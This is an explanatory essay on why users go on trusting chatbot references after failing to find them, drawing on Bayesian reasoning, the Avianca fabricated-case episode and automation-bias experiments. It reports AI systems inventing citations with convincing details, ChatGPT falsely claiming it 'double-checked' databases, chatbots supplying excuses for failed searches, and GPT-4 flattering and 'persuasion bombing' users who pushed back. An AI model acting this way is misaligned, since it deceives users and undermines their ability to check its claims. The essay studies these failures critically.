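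The last row assumes a librarian who misses 5 percent of real articles, whatever the student's own skill. If the librarian finds nothing either, the article is almost certainly invented. That should also restore most of the student's confidence in herself, because it explains why she found nothing. A student too embarrassed to ask for help gets neither the answer nor the renewed confidence. People seem able to give more weight to a better source. In another experiment by Hahn and colleagues, 73 participants rated arguments from reliable sources at 5.58 on average and those from unreliable sources at 3.21. Whether the evidence was positive or negative made much less difference, with averages of 4.53 and 4.27.

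All this assumes that the student thinks a fabrication is possible. If she gives it a probability of zero, her prior odds are infinite, and no number of empty searches will change them. She then blames each failure entirely on herself, and her confidence in her own ability drops from 0.70 to 0.13 after one search and to about 0.01 after two. Schwartz was close to this position when, by his account, it had never occurred to him that ChatGPT could invent a case. Someone in that position has to learn from another source that chatbots make things up before they can learn anything about the chatbot from an empty search.

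Even a very small probability that a reference is invented is enough to avoid the trap. Suppose a user thinks that one reference in a thousand is invented, and runs three independent searches that each miss 5 percent of real items. If all three find nothing, the user's confidence that the reference is real should fall from 0.999 to 0.98 after the first search, 0.71 after the second, and 0.11 after the third.

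### When an empty search should raise belief

Silence can be evidence for a claim. Young and colleagues had 325 people read dialogues in which a politician ignores a question. When a reporter asked whether the government's tax reforms had worsened the nation's debt and the politician said nothing, participants became more inclined to think the reforms had. The effect was larger if the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member of parliament, and if the question came up in parliament, where lying was illegal. A separate group estimated how biased, expert and constrained each politician would be. Predictions from those estimates explained 98 percent of the variation in the average ratings across the eight dialogues.

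The minister's silence is informative because the minister could have issued a denial, whereas a search box can't choose how to respond. Suppose a user suspects an archive of hiding an embarrassing file, as the Red Cross seems to have feared some readers might. The search comes up empty whether the archive is hiding the file or the file doesn't exist, so the user has reason to keep the belief but not to strengthen it. More generally, if searches never find invented items, P(null | fabricated) is already 1. P(null | real) can't be higher than that, so an empty search can't make it more likely that the item is real.

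An empty search should raise belief that an item is real only if the search finds invented items more often than real ones. This is unlikely but possible. A careless searcher could mistake a similar real title, or another author's copy of the invented reference, for a match, while a real letter in an uncatalogued archive box may leave no trace online. If a search finds nothing for 98 percent of real items and 80 percent of invented ones, an empty result should raise belief from 0.90 to 0.92.

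But if these figures are right, finding the item should lower belief to 0.47, because a match turns up for 2 percent of real items and 20 percent of invented ones. *Update Yourself Incrementally* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the general principle: the average of the beliefs a person might end up with, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must equal the belief they started with. Here the search comes up empty 96.2 percent of the time, so the small rise in belief after an empty search balances the large fall after a rare match.

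A researcher could test whether a rise in trust is coherent by asking the student, before she searches, what she would conclude from finding the article and what she would conclude from not finding it. If she says that either result would make her more confident, she is wrong about at least one of them. Asking afterwards is less useful, because she can then adjust her account of the other outcome to fit.

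### Thinking more of the chatbot and less of the article

The student in the example thought more highly of the chatbot because it seemed to know literature that Google lacks. She didn't say that the article was now more likely to exist. Belief in a source can rise while belief in one of its claims falls, and this part of her reaction might be defensible.

Suppose she gives a 30 percent chance to the chatbot drawing on a deep literature outside her search tools. If it does, her search would miss 90 percent of the real articles it cites; otherwise, it would miss 5 percent. Either way, she thinks 10 percent of its references are invented. After an empty search, her belief that the chatbot draws on this literature should rise from 30 to 73 percent, because an empty search is more likely if it does. Her belief that the article exists should fall from 90 to 73 percent. She can't then raise that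 figure because the chatbot now seems better read, since the calculation already allows for this and she would be counting the same empty search twice. Wider reading also doesn't make the chatbot more reliable, and her trust should depend on its reliability.

The source may gain more credit if it predicted the failure. Suppose the chatbot warned her that she wouldn't find the article online, and she thinks it equally likely that the chatbot knows what the databases hold or that the warning is just a stock phrase. If the chatbot knows, a search would miss 98 percent of the real articles that come with this warning. If the warning is a stock phrase, a search would miss half of them. When she finds nothing, her belief that the chatbot knows the databases should rise from 0.50 to 0.64, while her belief that the article exists should fall from 0.90 to 0.87.

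A chatbot risks little by making this prediction, however, because nobody will find an article that doesn't exist. If a careless chatbot invents nine out of ten of the references it gives with this warning, the warning will come true 95 percent of the time. A failed search is therefore little evidence that the chatbot knows the databases rather than making things up. Predicting that the student could find the article on a particular shelf in a particular library would be a much better test.

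### How much blame an excuse can take

The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment tests several hypotheses together, so a failed prediction shows that at least one is wrong but not which. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, describes how the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice protected Newton's theory of gravity by proposing a planet nobody had seen. He predicted Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and astronomers found it in 1846. He also predicted a planet called Vulcan from irregularities in Mercury's orbit. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it does not exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without it. Le Verrier reasoned the same way both times, so we can't tell from an excuse's form whether it is a good one.

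Michael Strevens, in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), worked out how to divide the blame. Let h be the main belief, here that the article exists, and a the auxiliary hypothesis, here that the search would find it if it did. The empty search shows that h and a can't both be true. If that is all it shows, the new belief in h is:

P(h | null) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)]

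The numerator is the chance that the article exists and the search misses it. The denominator is the total chance of an empty search, whether or not the article exists. P(a | h) is coverage, which is 0.725 for the student of uncertain skill, and the formula gives 0.71 again. If she had started at 0.50 instead of 0.90, the same search would have left her at 0.22. A firmly held belief survives a failed search better because the searcher has more reason to doubt the search than the belief. But any belief falls at least a little, unless it began at certainty or the search had no chance of success.

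Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman, in *Bayesian Confirmation and Auxiliary Hypotheses Revisited* (2005), object that Strevens's simplifying assumption is much stronger than it looks, because the evidence may bear on the main belief in ways other than ruling out the combination. This can easily happen in a literature search. While looking for her article, the student might notice that its supposed author works on a different subject, or that the journal changed its name in 1991. The assumption also excludes the unusual case where searches find some invented items, so we can't use the formula to prove that belief never rises. But the assumption fits well when the search simply returns an empty results page.

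Gershman uses this mathematics to explain why people hold on to beliefs so stubbornly. He argues that they can do so while reasoning correctly, if they assume that only a few explanations are plausible and that each plausible one makes the outcome nearly certain. There is some evidence that people do think this way. In one experiment he describes, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it. "The journal isn't online" is an excuse of this kind, because it fully explains the empty search. If the student assumed that a bad searcher misses every article, instead of 80 percent of them, her belief after the failure would be 0.75 instead of 0.71.

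In *Troubles with Bayesianism*, Mandelbaum (2018) argues that no account of this kind can describe how people change their minds. His main evidence is a 1975 study by Daniel Batson, in which people read an article reporting that newly found letters proved the New Testament a fraud. Among those who already believed that Jesus was the Son of God, those who rejected the article didn't change their view, while those who accepted it believed more strongly than before. A Bayesian might say that these believers saw the letters as an attack that a false religion wouldn't attract, but Mandelbaum replies that this could explain only the people who thought the letters were fake.

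If the result is sound, it shows that trust can rise for reasons that no starting beliefs would justify. The effect is probably rare. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 participants and found that none strengthened the belief it was meant to correct. Mandelbaum expects the effect only for beliefs that people identify with, so it is unlikely to explain the student's reaction.

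He also describes milder cases that are closer to hers. In experiments by Craig Anderson and colleagues, participants formed a theory about whether risk-takers make better or worse firefighters, then largely kept it after seeing data that pointed the other way. Probably few of them cared much about the answer. Their trust in the theory failed to fall even though the evidence contradicted it, which is harder to excuse than keeping a belief after a null result.

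Gershman leaves open whether people are rational in this way. He writes that researchers would have to measure people's starting beliefs and their views of the evidence separately, then compare the predicted change in belief with the actual change, and that nobody had yet done this systematically. In the student's case, researchers would have to ask her, before she knows what this search finds, how often she thinks her searches miss real articles.

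### Checking the excuse

It can be reasonable to explain away one failed search, but not a long series of them. In *Bayesian Belief Protection*, Poth and Dolega (2022) argue that conspiracy believers can be rational in giving up a side assumption to save a central belief, but go wrong in the long run, when they never arrive at a stable set of beliefs that the evidence supports. Similarly, a student who blames the journal's age for one missing article may be right. If she then blames a misspelt author's name for the second, a paywall for the third and the library for the fourth, she should start to wonder whether the articles exist.

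She can also test the excuse directly. In the 1920s, two laboratories disagreed about whether certain atoms gave off particles under bombardment. Assistants in Hans Pettersson's laboratory saw flashes on a screen, and Ernest Rutherford's assistants did not. As Gershman tells it, James Chadwick settled the matter by having Pettersson's assistants watch the screen when no particles could reach it. They reported just as many flashes.

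The student can do the equivalent by searching in the same way for articles she knows are real, such as five titles from a printed 1994 issue of the same journal. If she finds all five, she is searching well, and her belief in the chatbot's article should drop from 0.71 to 0.31. If she finds none, her excuse is good, and her belief can return to 0.88. This takes a few minutes, and she would learn far more from either result than from searching again for the missing article.

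In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer thinks that missing evidence is valuable mainly because it leads to this kind of follow-up. The usual view is that absence counts when we would strongly expect to find something. Brewer objects that researchers who study the deep past seldom expect to find much, yet still appeal to absence. He argues that they are justified because it gives them a framework for investigating the auxiliary hypotheses. This is consistent with the calculation above, which also gives a weak search little weight, but it changes what a sensible user would do next. At 0.71, the student should focus less on deciding whether she believes the article and more on finding out how good her search was.

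### Where the starting belief should come from

The 0.90 was an assumption, and a user's starting point should depend on how often the chatbot invents references of this kind. *New sources of inaccuracy?* cites a 2025 study by Volk and colleagues in which ChatGPT invented 0.6 percent of its academic references on scientific topics with a broad consensus. In HalluHard, the failure rate was 6.4 percent for GPT-5.2-thinking with web search. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, it was 21.3 percent for the references that Claude Opus 4.8 supplied without web search.

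If we treat each of these rates as the chance that a reference is invented, an empty search with a miss rate of 0.275 would leave the student's belief that it is invented at 0.98, 0.80 and 0.50. The rates come from different models, prompts and definitions of failure, so we can't use them to rank subjects by risk.

An obscure article is more likely to be fabricated, and a search is more likely to miss it if it is real. If an obscure article has a 60 percent chance of being real, and searches in its field miss 80 percent of real articles, an empty search should lower belief only from 60 to 55 percent. If a prominent recent article has a 98 percent chance of being real, and the search misses 5 percent of such articles, belief should fall from 98 to 71 percent. The user should be much more surprised not to find the prominent article, but should still be more confident that it exists.

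### True claims that a user can't check

Chatbots also make true claims that most users can't confirm. In 2026 AI systems proved mathematical theorems that had been open for decades, and the proof-checking program Lean confirmed the proofs, but very few people can follow them. Someone who reads such a proof and can't tell whether it works is right to blame their own limits, because they would be just as unable to tell if it were wrong. If a reader would fail to confirm 99 percent of correct proofs and all incorrect ones, then failing to confirm a proof should lower their belief that it is correct from 0.900 to 0.899.

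So the fact that a claim is beyond someone counts neither for nor against it. An AI can be excellent at proofs and unreliable at recalling references, so its ability to write proofs that readers can't follow doesn't show that a journal they can't find exists. We know the proofs are right because a separate program, Lean, checked every step, but a reference that a model produced from memory has had no such check. A proof that a chatbot writes in an ordinary conversation may not have been checked in Lean either.

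A user who can't follow a proof can still check whether Lean accepted it. They then only have to rely on someone else to judge whether the formal statement Lean checked means the same as the theorem in ordinary language. Mathematicians can often do this much faster than they could check the proof.

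## How the AI's answers excuse the failed check

The student based her excuse on details the chatbot had given her. It had told her that the article appeared in a small journal in 1994, so it was easy to believe that nobody had put it online. The chatbot had also given her a volume and page numbers, which made her less likely to suspect that the article didn't exist. If she goes back and asks whether the article is real, the chatbot may say that it is.

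### Details that read as evidence

Schwartz told the court that he couldn't imagine ChatGPT making up several cases, partly because they looked so complete, with captions, "the names of the judges from the correct locations", and detailed facts and legal analysis. "Varghese" had a docket number and named three real judges. But Castel found that one of the judges sits on a different appeals court and that the docket number belongs to another case. "Varghese" also quotes from other decisions that don't exist, and a second invented case, "Petersen v. Iran Air", cites itself as a precedent.

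A reader can check each of these details. The clerk of the appeals court, for example, confirmed that nobody called Varghese had been a party to a case there since electronic filing began in 2010. But to a reader who doesn't check, the details suggest that someone has seen the decision. That is a fair inference with people, because a colleague who gives you a page number has usually seen the page. A language model can produce a page number as easily for an invented article as for a real one, so the number is hardly any evidence that the article exists.

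Some invented references include a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers attach to articles. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* reports that models occasionally wrote correctly formatted DOIs that were not valid. Under one set of instructions, they frequently left the DOI out or wrote "n/a". Anyone can catch a false DOI by pasting it into a browser, so leaving it out removes the quickest check. The omission would not look odd in a reference from 1994, when DOIs did not exist.

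Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello argue that a citation to a long video serves more as a signal of trustworthiness than as a reference, because very few users will search the video for one detail. They also suggest that an exact percentage may make a claim sound more authoritative even if the video never mentions it. Their audit measured errors in the claims, not viewers' reactions, so their account of how viewers respond is only a plausible guess.

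*When Hallucinations Travel* measures how people react to an AI's false claims, in two preregistered studies with 295 and 242 participants. Participants read standard information about medications, then an AI reply containing milder or more severe false claims, and then chose a medication. In the first study, the more severe claims changed how participants understood one of the risks and how they weighed a drug's onset and duration. These claims also made participants more confused about where information had come from, especially when the AI had invented a causal mechanism.

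In the second study, participants talked through their decisions. Those who had received the more severe claims used more of the AI's content in their reasoning, evaluated it less critically and relied less on the original information. They were also worse at reasoning about sources when they later recalled the conversation. The more severe claims had more limited effects on what participants passed on afterwards and on their later reflections.

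The participants in these studies had already read reliable information and could have compared the AI's reply with it. None of them ran a search that found nothing, so the results mainly concern whether people check at all. But the confusion about sources could matter after a failed search too. Suppose the chatbot also told the student that cold slows the cells that repair tendons, and a week later she remembers hearing this in a lecture. Failing to find the article would then barely weaken her belief about ice baths, because she would think she had a second source for it.

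### A reason why nothing turned up

A chatbot can also explain in advance why an item will be hard to find. eDiscovery Today's *Craig Ball Got ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the lawyer Craig Ball asked ChatGPT about eight cases that do not exist. ChatGPT named the judges and summarised the rulings, after warning that such details can be "difficult to verify without accessing the official opinions or dockets". Kelly Rankin, a federal judge in Wyoming, had been unable to identify the cases by their Westlaw numbers or find the Wyoming ones in his court's filing system.

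Taken literally, the warning is good advice, and ChatGPT also told Ball to consult the official opinion or docket, which would reveal the problem. But someone who only searches the web and finds nothing can remember the warning and explain the failed search without blaming the chatbot. ChatGPT also claimed in the warning that it had identified judges "from publicly available sources" where possible, which makes it sound like a careful researcher who had run into the same difficulty.

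People seem to find an AI's verdict more convincing when it comes with a reason, even a false one. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI and could revise their answer. Some saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model. The feedback was correct for some headlines and wrong for others.

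The researchers estimated that a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false explanation raised belief in the false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by another 0.72. False explanations also moved people's ratings more than honest ones did, though the researchers had not preregistered that comparison. One possible reason is that a false explanation often goes against what people already believe, so their ratings have further to move.

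People were less easily convinced that a false headline was true when the explanation did not logically support that verdict. This would not protect the student, because "the journal was never digitised" would logically explain an empty search. Scoring well on a test of careful thinking did not reliably protect participants either. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more inclined to believe a false headline after reading a false explanation for it.

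Danry and colleagues selected the most relevant and least repetitive of GPT-3's explanations, so they measured the effect of well-chosen false explanations rather than typical ones. Their participants also could not look anything up. The paper opens with an imagined case much like the student's, in which someone searches for a surprising headline about vaccines, finds little because the story is new, and asks an AI assistant, which defends the headline. When the person consults the website of the CDC, the US public health agency, the assistant replies that the site is too limited to give the full picture. The experiment tested only the effect of a first explanation, not whether an assistant could persuade someone to dismiss a failed check.

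*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), a much older paper, tested whether an explanation can restore trust in a machine after people have seen it fail. In three studies, students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base, and said whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable.

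The students did not lose this trust when they had an explanation of why the aid might err. The explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when the aid's performance did not justify this. Such an explanation can be useful, because someone who knows what causes an aid to err can ignore the aid in those situations, but it doesn't make the aid more accurate.

This is more like the student's rating climbing from 40 back to 65 than rising from 70 to 80. The students in the experiment began by trusting the aid, and the explanation protected or restored trust that they would otherwise have lost because of its errors. That is good evidence that an excuse can help trust recover, but it leaves open whether an excuse can raise trust above where it began.

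The students at Cameron knew that the aid had made mistakes, and the explanation gave them a reason to forgive those mistakes. The physiotherapy student hears an excuse for an empty search, which implies that the chatbot made no error. This might make the excuse more effective, since her trust may never fall in the first place. But she also gets no feedback. If she accepts a new excuse for each missing article, she never learns how many were invented, whereas someone who sees an aid fail on slide after slide can eventually learn how bad it is.

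The source of the explanation differs too. The chatbot is explaining why its own reference is missing, so its excuse is only as reliable as the original answer. A careful user would give the excuse little weight until she had confirmed it elsewhere, for example by asking the library whether anyone had digitised the journal. We can't tell from the Cameron experiments how many users are that careful.

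### Asking the chatbot again

Schwartz eventually asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was a real case. ChatGPT said it was and repeated the citation. When he asked for its source, it apologised for "the confusion earlier" and wrote that "upon double-checking" it had found that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. He also asked whether the other cases were fake, and it said they were real too. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, reproduces these replies from his screenshots.

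ChatGPT had no access to either database, so it can't have double-checked anything in them. The reply only repeated the original claim, but the apology made it look like the result of a second, more careful search. Schwartz's firm subscribed to neither database, so if he had believed the reply, it would have explained why his own search on Fastcase had failed. ChatGPT also mentioned the Federal Reporter, where he could have checked the citation in a few minutes.

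We don't know whether Schwartz believed it, because he gave the court two incompatible accounts. In his affidavit of 25 May, he attached the undated screenshots and said that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content". Castel thought this strongly suggested that Schwartz had asked before one of his two filings and that the replies had misled him. In his declaration of 6 June, Schwartz said he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions on 4 May. He wrote that by then he "highly suspected" that the case was not real, and that the reply confirmed his suspicion because it contradicted what the court and Avianca's lawyers were saying.

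In the first account the reassurance sustained his trust, but in the second it destroyed what trust he had left. Castel treated the change of story as evidence of bad faith, so neither version is reliable evidence of how reassurance affects people. The second is at least believable, because a user who knows that a judge has searched for a case without success has a reason to doubt the chatbot's assurance that it is on Westlaw. The physiotherapy student has only her own search as evidence against the chatbot's answer, and she already doubts her search.

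Some of ChatGPT's replies in that period were less confident. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) gives examples of its apologies, including "I cannot provide actual citations as I do not have browsing capabilities." That reply would have served Schwartz much better. But users who received messages in which ChatGPT said it could not do something were less likely to return. If those messages caused people to leave, a company that wants returning users would have a reason to discourage the more honest reply.

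When users question a chatbot's answer, it can also respond with more persuasion instead of a correction. In a study described by MIT Sloan, 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that GPT-4 used more of these tactics, such as flattery, the more the consultants pushed back. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that people who tried to check an answer received large amounts of data and analysis they had not asked for. The researchers called this "persuasion bombing".

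The consultants were judging a business recommendation, which no database could have settled, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Recording its tactics also doesn't show how often they changed anyone's mind. Still, the extra data could easily create the problem described in *When Hallucinations Travel*, where people took up the AI's false content and lost track of its source. A student who asks about one missing article and receives four more references and a summary of the mechanism may feel that the claim is well supported, even if she hasn't checked any of it and all the support comes from the same chatbot.

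### Standing by an answer or taking it back

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often current models defend an invented reference, admit inventing it or blame the search when a user says they can't find it. Researchers have studied several similar situations, mostly in models that newer ones have replaced.

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, measured how often models take back a wrong answer without being prompted to. They asked three small open models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City", supplied a wrong answer the model had previously given, such as Hillary Clinton, and let the model continue writing. They used only wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked separately, for instance, where Clinton was born. Even so, the best model took back only about a quarter of its wrong answers on one set of questions, and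 the worst took back 1.5 percent on another. When the models did take an answer back, they were usually right to.

To find out why, Yang and Jia trained a simple classifier to detect from a model's internal activity whether the model was treating an answer as correct. The classifier was better at predicting whether the model would retract an answer than whether the answer was correct. The models retracted more than 70 percent of all answers, including correct ones, when the researchers shifted the internal activity towards "incorrect", and almost none when they shifted it towards "correct".

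So a model can continue as if its wrong answer were right even though it would give the correct fact in another conversation. This gives users a reason to ask a factual question in a new conversation instead of asking "Are you sure?" in the old one. That may not help with an obscure article, because the model may have no facts about it in either conversation. The experiment also didn't include a user reporting a failed search, so its figures don't show how a model would respond to the student.

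Other tests have examined how models respond when users push them towards a falsehood. *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (2025) describes a three-step test. A model first writes true and false statements about a book or film, then judges in a separate conversation which ones are true. Finally, the researchers present one of its false statements as true, with remarks such as "For me, I really love the scene where …". The researchers report in Stuff (2026) that models may accept a statement they had earlier identified as false. According to RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, the latest version of a model was not always the most resistant.

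This suggests that the user can also supply the excuse for an empty search, and the chatbot may agree with it. If the student writes, "I couldn't find it, but I suppose a journal that old was never digitised?", she invites the chatbot to say yes, and she might then treat its agreement as independent confirmation of her guess. The researchers used films and books, so whether models agree as easily with an excuse for a failed search remains to be tested.

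Evidence also suggests that newer models correct themselves more readily. According to the University of Arizona, a study in *Scientific Reports* tested seven models and found that GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation when a conversation repeated false statements, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least likely. In one condition, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected their errors every time. But all seven models were more susceptible on obscure topics, and a missing article is usually obscure. Newer models may also give users fewer fabricated references to ask about. Earlier work cited by Naboulsi found that GPT-3.5 fabricated 55 percent of its references in academic queries, compared with 18 percent for GPT-4.

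OpenAI has tried asking the model directly for an admission. *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a confession as a second output, separate from the answer the user receives. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives results for a version of GPT-5 trained to produce one. Across five tests designed to measure hallucination, the model admitted about 93 percent of its hallucinations: it hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2 percent of cases, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9 percent. It also confessed to hallucinations that had not happened in another 11 percent of cases, or about a fifth of the cases where it had not hallucinated.

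False admissions matter because a chatbot that admits a mistake whenever a user doubts it is not much more informative than one that never does. After her failed search, the student's belief in the article should be 0.71. The table shows how asking the chatbot a second question should affect that belief, using rates invented for illustration.

| How the chatbot behaves when she asks again | Belief if it says the article is real | Belief if it takes the article back |
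|---|---|---|
| It stands by 95% of real articles and 90% of invented ones | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| It stands by 95% of real articles and 40% of invented ones | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| It stands by 50% of real articles and 40% of invented ones | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The first chatbot's reassurance is almost no evidence that an article exists, because it would say the same about nearly any article. The third takes back as many invented articles as the second, but it also takes back so many real ones that its admission should barely change her mind. To measure how well a model responds to a failed check, researchers would therefore have to test it on both real and invented articles, telling it each time that they couldn't find the article.

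The problem may continue even after a chatbot admits a mistake. Axios observes that when a user points out a mistake, a chatbot often replies that the user is exactly right and then makes another. If the student's chatbot apologises for the 1994 article and replaces it with one from 1996, she has a new reference to check, and she may trust this one more because the chatbot has just admitted that the last one was wrong.

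## What experiments with automated aids show about checking and still believing

Psychologists studied how people check a machine's advice long before chatbots existed, mostly with computers that monitor aircraft or industrial plants. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey trace the idea of automation bias to Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who argued in 1996 that people may use a decision aid "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing." For example, a pilot who reads on a screen that the left engine has failed may act on the message without looking at the engine gauges.

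Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's advice more weight than other available information warrants. It can lead to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and to commission errors, in which they follow the machine when it is wrong. If the physiotherapy student cites an article the chatbot invented, she makes a commission error.

### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

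In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave two explanations for commission errors. People may not look for other evidence, or they may find it and discount it because it contradicts the computer's output. The student did look, so only the second explanation could apply to her. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information", but adds that people may also overlook signs of an error.

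*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates flew a simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right, so participants had no good reason to believe the aid when it contradicted the gauges or map.

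The aid gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. Participants followed 3.92 of them on average, and only one person followed none. The aid also failed to announce six events. Participants with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, while those without it missed 0.18. Overall, participants with the aid still did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

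These participants estimated that the aid's instructions were right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. They did not report great trust in the aid, yet they relied on it over gauges they knew to be perfect. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map made more commission errors.

In a second experiment, 144 students flew the simulation alone or in pairs. Neither having a partner nor seeing the word "Verify" with every instruction made a detectable difference to the number of commission errors. Participants who had learned about commission errors and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training.

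The simulation could not show whether participants had looked at the gauges before following the aid. To find out whether people discount evidence they know about, Skitka's group gave 70 other students a written scenario. A pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which differed in how reliable the computer and the gauges were and how far the nearest airport was.

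The average was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). Students mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear power station gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they fail to look. Skitka thought this was good news, because designers would find it very hard to help people who looked and then discounted what they saw.

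But the averages hide differences between people. In the aircraft scenario, many students leaned towards the computer and many others towards the gauges, and the two groups cancelled out. In the nuclear scenario, students also preferred doing something to doing nothing. The average was 0.36 when the computer recommended shutting down the reactor and −0.38 when the gauges did. The aid in the flight simulation always told people to press a button, so a preference for action may account for some of the commission errors there.

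The scenarios also told the students exactly what the gauges showed. The scenarios are good evidence that people do not generally devalue information they have understood, but someone checking a real machine has to take in the information first.

### Looking without seeing

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded what people looked at before they accepted a machine's advice. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system that kept the air in a space capsule breathable. Occasionally a valve leaked or stuck, or another part failed, and a red alarm came on. The participant had to identify the fault and order a repair, and the repair took a minute. The alarm turned green if the repair was right and stayed red if it was wrong.

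An automated aid suggested a diagnosis for each fault, which participants could check against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent changes. Each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, and then appeared for ten seconds, so the computer's log showed which readings each participant had opened. Every fault had its own symptoms, and participants could confirm or reject most diagnoses with two to four readings. For the most complicated faults, they also had to adjust the system and see how it responded. The experimenters had taught participants to diagnose the faults by hand, told them the aid was not perfect and instructed them to check each diagnosis.

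In the first experiment, 42 participants had the aid and 14 worked without it. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 followed it. Of the 14 without the aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. Seven of the 18 who followed the aid had skipped at least one of the readings they needed to see that it was wrong, but the other 11 had opened all of them.

Participants who caught the aid's error spent longer on each reading when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, as if puzzled. Those who followed its wrong diagnosis spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suspected that this second group still looked at the readings but had stopped paying attention to what they saw.

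They tested this in a second experiment with 88 participants. As soon as a participant accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped. The experimenters then asked which diagnosis the aid had proposed, which readings the participant had opened and how the important ones compared. Eleven people had followed the wrong diagnosis:

- Six had not opened all the readings they needed.
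- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen.
- One had opened them all, knew that they contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

Three of the four who misreported the readings said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much too low. The fourth could not recall how two readings compared, although he had opened both, according to the log. The man who knew of the contradiction could not clearly explain his decision. Only four of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis could not recall all the readings they had checked.

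So people can check a machine's claim, have the evidence against it on the screen and still accept the claim, but only one of the 11 errors was classified as deliberate discounting. With so few errors, the estimated rate is very rough. If we treat them as a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from below 1 percent to about 41 percent. The classification also depends on what people remembered just after deciding. Someone could have noticed the low flow, trusted the aid and then remembered the flow as normal because that fitted the diagnosis. The timing in the first experiment makes inattention more likely, since a person who noticed a contradiction would probably have paused over it.

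*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a paper on software that helps doctors detect prescribing errors, cites findings of the same pattern, in which people follow wrong advice after opening enough information to see that it is wrong. It also reports that people who check more make fewer commission errors, so checking helps even though it often fails.

### What one failure does to trust

Manzey and colleagues also varied what participants experienced before the final wrong diagnosis. They randomly assigned participants to four groups of 22. Two groups saw the aid fail on its first diagnosis, and the other two saw only correct diagnoses until the final one.

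| Experience before the final wrong diagnosis | Participants who followed it |
|---|---|
| 5 correct diagnoses | 6 of 22 |
| 20 correct diagnoses | 3 of 22 |
| A wrong diagnosis, then 5 correct ones | 0 of 22 |
| A wrong diagnosis, then 20 correct ones | 2 of 22 |

Among people who had never seen the aid fail, 20.4 percent (nine people) followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5 percent (two people) of those who had. The difference was statistically significant despite the small numbers. The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference. Fewer people made the error after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, although Manzey and colleagues had expected a long run of good advice to make people more careless.

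The experimenters also asked the two groups with the longer sessions to rate their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale. Trust was fairly high after training. In the group without an early failure, it rose over the first three half-hour blocks, then fell sharply after the failure at the end, to slightly below where it had started. In the other group, it dropped after the early failure and was still low at the end of the first block, although the aid had made five correct diagnoses since then. Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to regain the trust lost in that one failure.

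Participants who had seen the early failure checked more than those who had not, even after their trust recovered. Over the session, they opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 percent in the other group. A questionnaire at the end of the third block would have suggested that the failure no longer mattered much, but the log showed that it still affected checking.

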